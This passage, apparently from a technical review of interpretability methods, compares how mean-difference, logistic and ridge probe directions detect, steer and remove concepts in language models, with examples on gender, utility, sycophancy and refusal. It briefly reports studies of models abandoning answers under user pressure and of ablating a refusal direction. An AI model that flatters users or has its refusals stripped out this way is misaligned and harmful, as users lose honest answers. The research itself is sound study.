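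The researchers removed the direction at all 80 layers because later layers can otherwise write the deleted component back. This reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 of 50 to 5 when the halves swapped roles. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 clarifying questions, even though it changed the wording of most answers.

### How much of the concept an ablation removes

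The algebra predicts that a mean difference will do better than a probe at removal. If a direction lies at an angle θ to Δμ, projecting it out leaves a gap between the class means of length

$$\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert\,\sin\theta$$

Removing a direction 70 degrees from Δμ, a typical angle for the lightly penalised directions that Sadeghi and Becker measured, leaves 94% of the gap between the class means. Removing Δμ itself leaves no gap and, as shown in the theory section, no linear information about the concept.

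In the earlier two-dimensional example, the Fisher discriminant detects the concept better than Δμ does, but removing it leaves more information about the concept behind. The discriminant has an AUROC of 0.991, and a new probe fitted after its removal still reaches 0.75. After Δμ is removed, a new probe scores no higher than 0.5.

### Gender directions in GPT-J

Before LEACE existed, Fabien Roger compared directions by removing them from the model. He looked for a gender direction in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using short sentences that differed only in gender.

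His main test was a swap. Take the sentences "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", keep the component along the candidate direction from the first, and take everything else from the second. If the direction carries all the gender information that the model uses, the next-token prediction should match that of the first sentence. Writing $\ell$ for the log-probability of a chosen next token, the score is

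$$\frac{\ell_{\text{mixed}}-\ell_{\text{second}}}{\ell_{\text{first}}-\ell_{\text{second}}}$$

which is 1 for a complete match with the first sentence and 0 if the component made no difference.

The weights of a linear classifier did badly, almost as badly as the difference between the model's output vectors for "she" and "he". RLACE, a method by Ravfogel and colleagues that searches for a direction whose removal stops linear classifiers from detecting the concept, did much better. Among these existing methods, only RLACE generalized to harder sentences and, to some extent, to French.

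Roger's own method, causal direction extraction, uses gradient descent to find the direction that makes the swap work best. It slightly outperformed RLACE on the swap, as expected, since it was trained on that objective. It also did better in an ablation, which is a more independent test. For the ablation, Roger replaced each activation's component along the direction with the median value instead of setting it to zero.

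He later became less enthusiastic. On web text in which a program had swapped pronouns and names, causal direction extraction worked much worse, while ablating the mean difference still worked reasonably well. The extracted direction may have overfitted the few sentence templates it was optimised on. Ablating the gender direction also failed to reduce bias consistently on benchmarks, so a direction that controls pronouns does not necessarily control everything people mean by gender bias.

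In a follow-up comment on other models, Roger wrote that the mean difference came close to RLACE with a tiny fraction of the compute. Theory predicts this, because a perfect solution to RLACE's search for a single direction would be the mean difference, Δμ.

### Three tests on the utility dataset

In a 2023 comparison on the Utility dataset, researchers tested the same directions by classification, steering and removal. The dataset contains pairs of scenarios, one more pleasant than the other. In one pair, someone forgets to wear a mask when visiting either a nursing home or a pet store. The researchers told Llama-2-7b-chat to consider the amount of happiness in each scenario and recorded its activations. They estimated directions on half of about 13,700 training examples and evaluated them on about 4,800 others.

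| Direction | How the researchers computed it | Effect of removal on a new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | Average difference within pairs | Large, comparable to LEACE |
| Principal component of differences | Leading axis of the pair differences | Large |
| Principal component of activations | Leading axis, without labels | Visible only on test data |
| K-means | Gap between two clusters found without labels | Visible only on test data |
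| "Love" minus "Hate" | Difference between two single words | None visible |
| Logistic | Logistic regression on the pair differences | None visible |

The class mean difference here is also a matched-pair difference. The logistic probe uses the pairs too, because it was trained on differences between paired activations, not on separate activations.

The logistic direction classified best, at about 83%. "Love" minus "Hate" reached about 78% without any training data, and even random directions reached around 60% in later layers. At layer 15, most of the directions had high cosines with one another, but the logistic direction had a low cosine with all the others.

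To test steering, the researchers had the model continue the openings of 500 scenarios under both a positive and a negative push, and used a sentiment classifier to check whether the positive push gave the more positive text. Most directions worked, best in the middle layers, but the logistic direction was clearly worse than the others in later layers. Text quality barely changed except at the very first layer, where steering produced nonsense. All the pushes in a layer had the same length, half that of the mean difference. This may still have favoured the mean difference, since Shafran and Geva found that a push along it changes the output more than an equally long push along a logistic probe.

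The removal test showed the largest differences between the directions. The researchers projected each direction out of the recorded activations, trained a new classifier on the other half of the training data, and measured how well it could still tell which scenario was more pleasant. Removing the logistic direction had no visible effect on the classifier's performance. Removing the class mean difference reduced it about as much as LEACE did.

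But neither of the two brought the new classifier's accuracy all the way down to 50%. The guarantee holds for the data used to compute the means, and the other half had slightly different means. When the researchers trained the new classifier on the half they had used for the removal, its accuracy did fall to about chance. It is still better to check on separate data, because a classifier can fail on the original half while the concept is still readable in other data.

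Another limitation of this test is that it removed the direction from stored activations but never ran the model on the edited activations. The result therefore shows how much linear information is left for a classifier. It doesn't show whether the model's own answers depend on the direction, although the test was meant to find out whether the direction is necessary for the model's understanding of utility.

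### Why the logistic direction did poorly

The researchers suggest that logistic regression picks up spurious correlations, which help with classification on this dataset but have no effect on later layers. This guess is reasonable, but none of their three tests checks it. They didn't identify any spurious feature or repeat the comparison on data without one.

A probe can produce the same results without any spurious correlation. In the two-channel example from neuroimaging, the filter recovers the signal perfectly, but projecting out the filter's direction leaves the signal readable. Sampling error may also have contributed, since the probe fit 4,096 weights to a few thousand differences.

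Changing the penalty would help distinguish these explanations. A strong penalty turns the probe towards the mean difference, so it should fix problems caused by noise cancelling or overfitting. It wouldn't remove a spurious feature that differs on average between the two classes, because the mean difference contains that feature too.

### Sycophancy

The 2023 removal test did not show what happens in a running model. A 2026 post, *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, tests this for mean differences and cross-validated logistic probes on two behaviours, sycophancy and refusal, in four model families. An ablation counts as successful if the behaviour becomes less frequent and the 95% confidence interval for the change excludes zero.

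The sycophancy result comes from layer 12 of a Llama 3 model:

| Test | Mean difference | Logistic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Detection on held-out data | AUROC of at least 0.91 | AUROC of at least 0.91 |
| Steering | Less sycophancy as the push grows | Less sycophancy as the push grows |
| Ablation | Less sycophancy | No clear change |

The first two tests alone give no reason to prefer either direction. Only the third shows that the model can remain sycophantic without the component along the logistic probe. That component may still have some influence, because "no clear change" could include a drop too small for the experiment to detect.

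The ranking varies by behaviour. In one of the refusal tests, on a Gemma 2 model, ablating the mean difference moved the behaviour 3 percentage points the wrong way, while ablating the logistic probe worked. The author attributes this to confounds. If Δμ consists mostly of a confound, projecting it out can remove the confound and leave most of the component that drives the behaviour.

To look for such cases, the author deletes the direction of greatest within-class variation from the activations, recomputes the mean difference, and measures its cosine with the original. This is a crude version of the ridge probe, which shrinks high-variance directions instead of deleting them. For sycophancy the cosine was 1.00, so the adjustment didn't change the direction. In the Gemma case it was 0.54, and ablating the adjusted direction did reduce the behaviour.

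A rule that keeps the plain mean difference when the cosine is at least 0.80, and otherwise uses the adjusted one, was correct in all 22 cases. However, the author chose the threshold on those same cases and says the claim that it transfers to other behaviours is the least certain. High within-class variance also doesn't prove that there is a confound. The cosine of 1.00 can explain why the mean difference worked for sycophancy, but not why the logistic probe failed. The angle between the two directions would be more useful for explaining that failure.

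The post also reports an AUROC of at least 0.91 for every direction, but its results list 0.49 for one mean difference direction, in a Mistral model. That direction never detected the behaviour, so its failed ablation doesn't show that a direction can detect a behaviour without controlling it. The sycophancy result doesn't have this problem.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablates directions in three models to study a behaviour close to sycophancy, in which a model gives up its answer under pressure from the user. Ablating the directions that scored 0.632 and 0.710 as probes had no effect on behaviour, while ablating the one that scored 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Even the probe that scored 0.632 was significantly better than chance, so statistical significance is a poor guide to whether the model uses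 a direction.

The researchers conclude that better probes are more likely to matter causally, but they compared only three models, which differ in more than probe quality. The logistic sycophancy probe above is also a counterexample to any simple threshold on probe quality, since it detected the behaviour very well and still failed the ablation.

### Information that survives the ablation

When an ablation changes nothing, the model may not need the concept, or the ablation may not have removed it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) proposes fitting a new probe to the ablated activations as a quick check. Jiang trained small models on tasks with an exact answer at every step, such as whether the bits so far contain an odd number of ones. He then ablated the direction of a logistic probe and fitted another.

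In 58 of 60 trained models, the new probe's accuracy after one deletion was within 0.02 of the original probe's. The ablation therefore left the information in place whether or not it reduced the model's accuracy. On a bracket-counting task, one deletion could reduce a model's accuracy by almost a third while the count remained perfectly readable. On the other two tasks, it reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%.

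Jiang gives the example of an activation that contains the same label twice, $h=(y,y)$. If the probe reads the first coordinate, projecting that coordinate out leaves a perfect copy of the label in the second. The class mean difference instead points along $(1,1)$, so removing it deletes both copies. Jiang ablated probe weights and not mean differences, so his results don't rule out that removing one direction can be enough for a concept with two classes. With more than two classes, removing all the linear information generally takes several directions.

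He instead repeatedly fitted a probe and deleted its direction, until no linear probe beat chance or he reached a limit of 100 directions in a 128-dimensional space. On the two tasks where deleting one direction had little effect, this removed 78% to 98% of the models' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%, so the models' accuracy had depended on the information that the probes found.

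Even this removes only what a linear probe can detect. In one run, a new probe scored 0.514 after 23 deletions, where chance is 0.5, yet the model still solved the task as well as before. It may have used the information in a nonlinear form. Ravfogel and colleagues had earlier tried to block nonlinear classifiers as well, but protecting against one kind didn't protect against another.

### Damage to other computations

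An ablation can also remove too much. On the bracket task, Jiang found that deleting 100 random directions cut the models' above-chance accuracy by between 31% and 64%, so a large loss after deleting 100 chosen directions would mean little without that random baseline. The comparison is much clearer at 32 directions for the transformer, which lost 83% when the chosen directions were deleted and 4% when random ones were.

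A single direction can also affect more than one behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added vectors for words such as "bread" to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and tested whether the model would report them. Ablating a mean difference for refusal raised the rate at which the model reported the added vectors from 10.8% to 63.8%, and raised false reports from 0% to 7.3%. The improvement seems to be due to more than general damage, because ablating random directions of matched size produced no such benefit at most settings. Someone who ablated refusal for another purpose would therefore have changed this behaviour unintentionally.

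*Decodability is Not Causality* tests which parts of a truth direction affect a model's answers. Ablating the whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. Ablating 16 sparse autoencoder features that were both aligned with the direction and important for the output flipped 12.1%, while ablating the 16 features most aligned with the direction flipped only 6.8%. Much of the direction's length therefore contributes little to the behaviour, and removing it risks side effects while changing few answers.

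One remedy is to subtract from the direction whatever it shares with abilities the researcher wants to keep. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) does this with a ridge regression, which fits the concept direction as a combination of the directions for those abilities. The overlap was small to begin with, and fell from about 7% to roughly zero. This regression isn't a ridge probe, because it adjusts an existing direction instead of predicting a label from activations.

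### Whether anyone has ablated a ridge probe

None of the studies discussed here ablated a true ridge probe. The nearest estimator is the "ridge mean difference" that García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, define as

$$(\Sigma_N+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Sigma_N$ is the covariance of the examples without the behaviour. It has the direction of a ridge probe if both classes have the same covariance. One version of their intervention deletes the component along this vector and then adds a chosen amount back. This combines ablation with steering, so its effect can't show what deletion alone would do.

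*From Behavior to Mechanism* compares the ridge probe with the mean difference for clarifying questions, but reports ablation only for the mean difference. Both detected the behaviour about equally well, with AUROCs on the two halves of the data of 0.96 and 0.91 for the ridge probe and 0.89 and 0.96 for the mean difference. The ridge probe was far less stable, with a cosine of 0.29 between its estimates from the two halves, compared with 0.82 for the mean difference. Having only 50 training prompts for 8,192 dimensions makes this a hard case for any estimator that uses a covariance matrix.

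*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses a true ridge regression, and swaps components instead of deleting them. It splits 500 word vectors into those that Gemma often noticed and those that it seldom noticed, and computes the difference between the two groups' means. The ridge regression predicts how often Gemma notices each vector. For each of the two resulting directions, the experiment either replaces a vector's component along it with that of a vector from the other group, or keeps that component and replaces everything else.

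| Vectors | Change | Noticed, mean difference | Noticed, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often noticed | None | 66.1% | 65.3% |
| Often noticed | Component swapped | 39.0% | 49.6% |
| Often noticed | Everything else swapped | 44.4% | 31.6% |
| Seldom noticed | None | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| Seldom noticed | Component swapped | 34.2% | 17.9% |
| Seldom noticed | Everything else swapped | 32.8% | 36.0% |

Swapping the component along the mean difference had a larger effect in both groups than swapping along the ridge direction, which left more of the relevant information in place. However, the swaps weren't matched for size. The mean difference almost coincides with the axis along which the word vectors vary most, so a swap along it probably changes the vector more. The two estimators also had different targets, since the mean difference was computed from a yes-or-no split and the ridge probe was fitted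 to a rate.

The only evidence on deletion itself is algebraic. In the two-dimensional example, ablating the ridge direction would leave 62% of the gap between the class means at λ = 0, 37% at λ = 1 and 8% at λ = 9. Ablating the direction of a heavily penalised ridge probe should therefore remove a concept almost as completely as ablating Δμ, provided the researcher has not standardised the activations.
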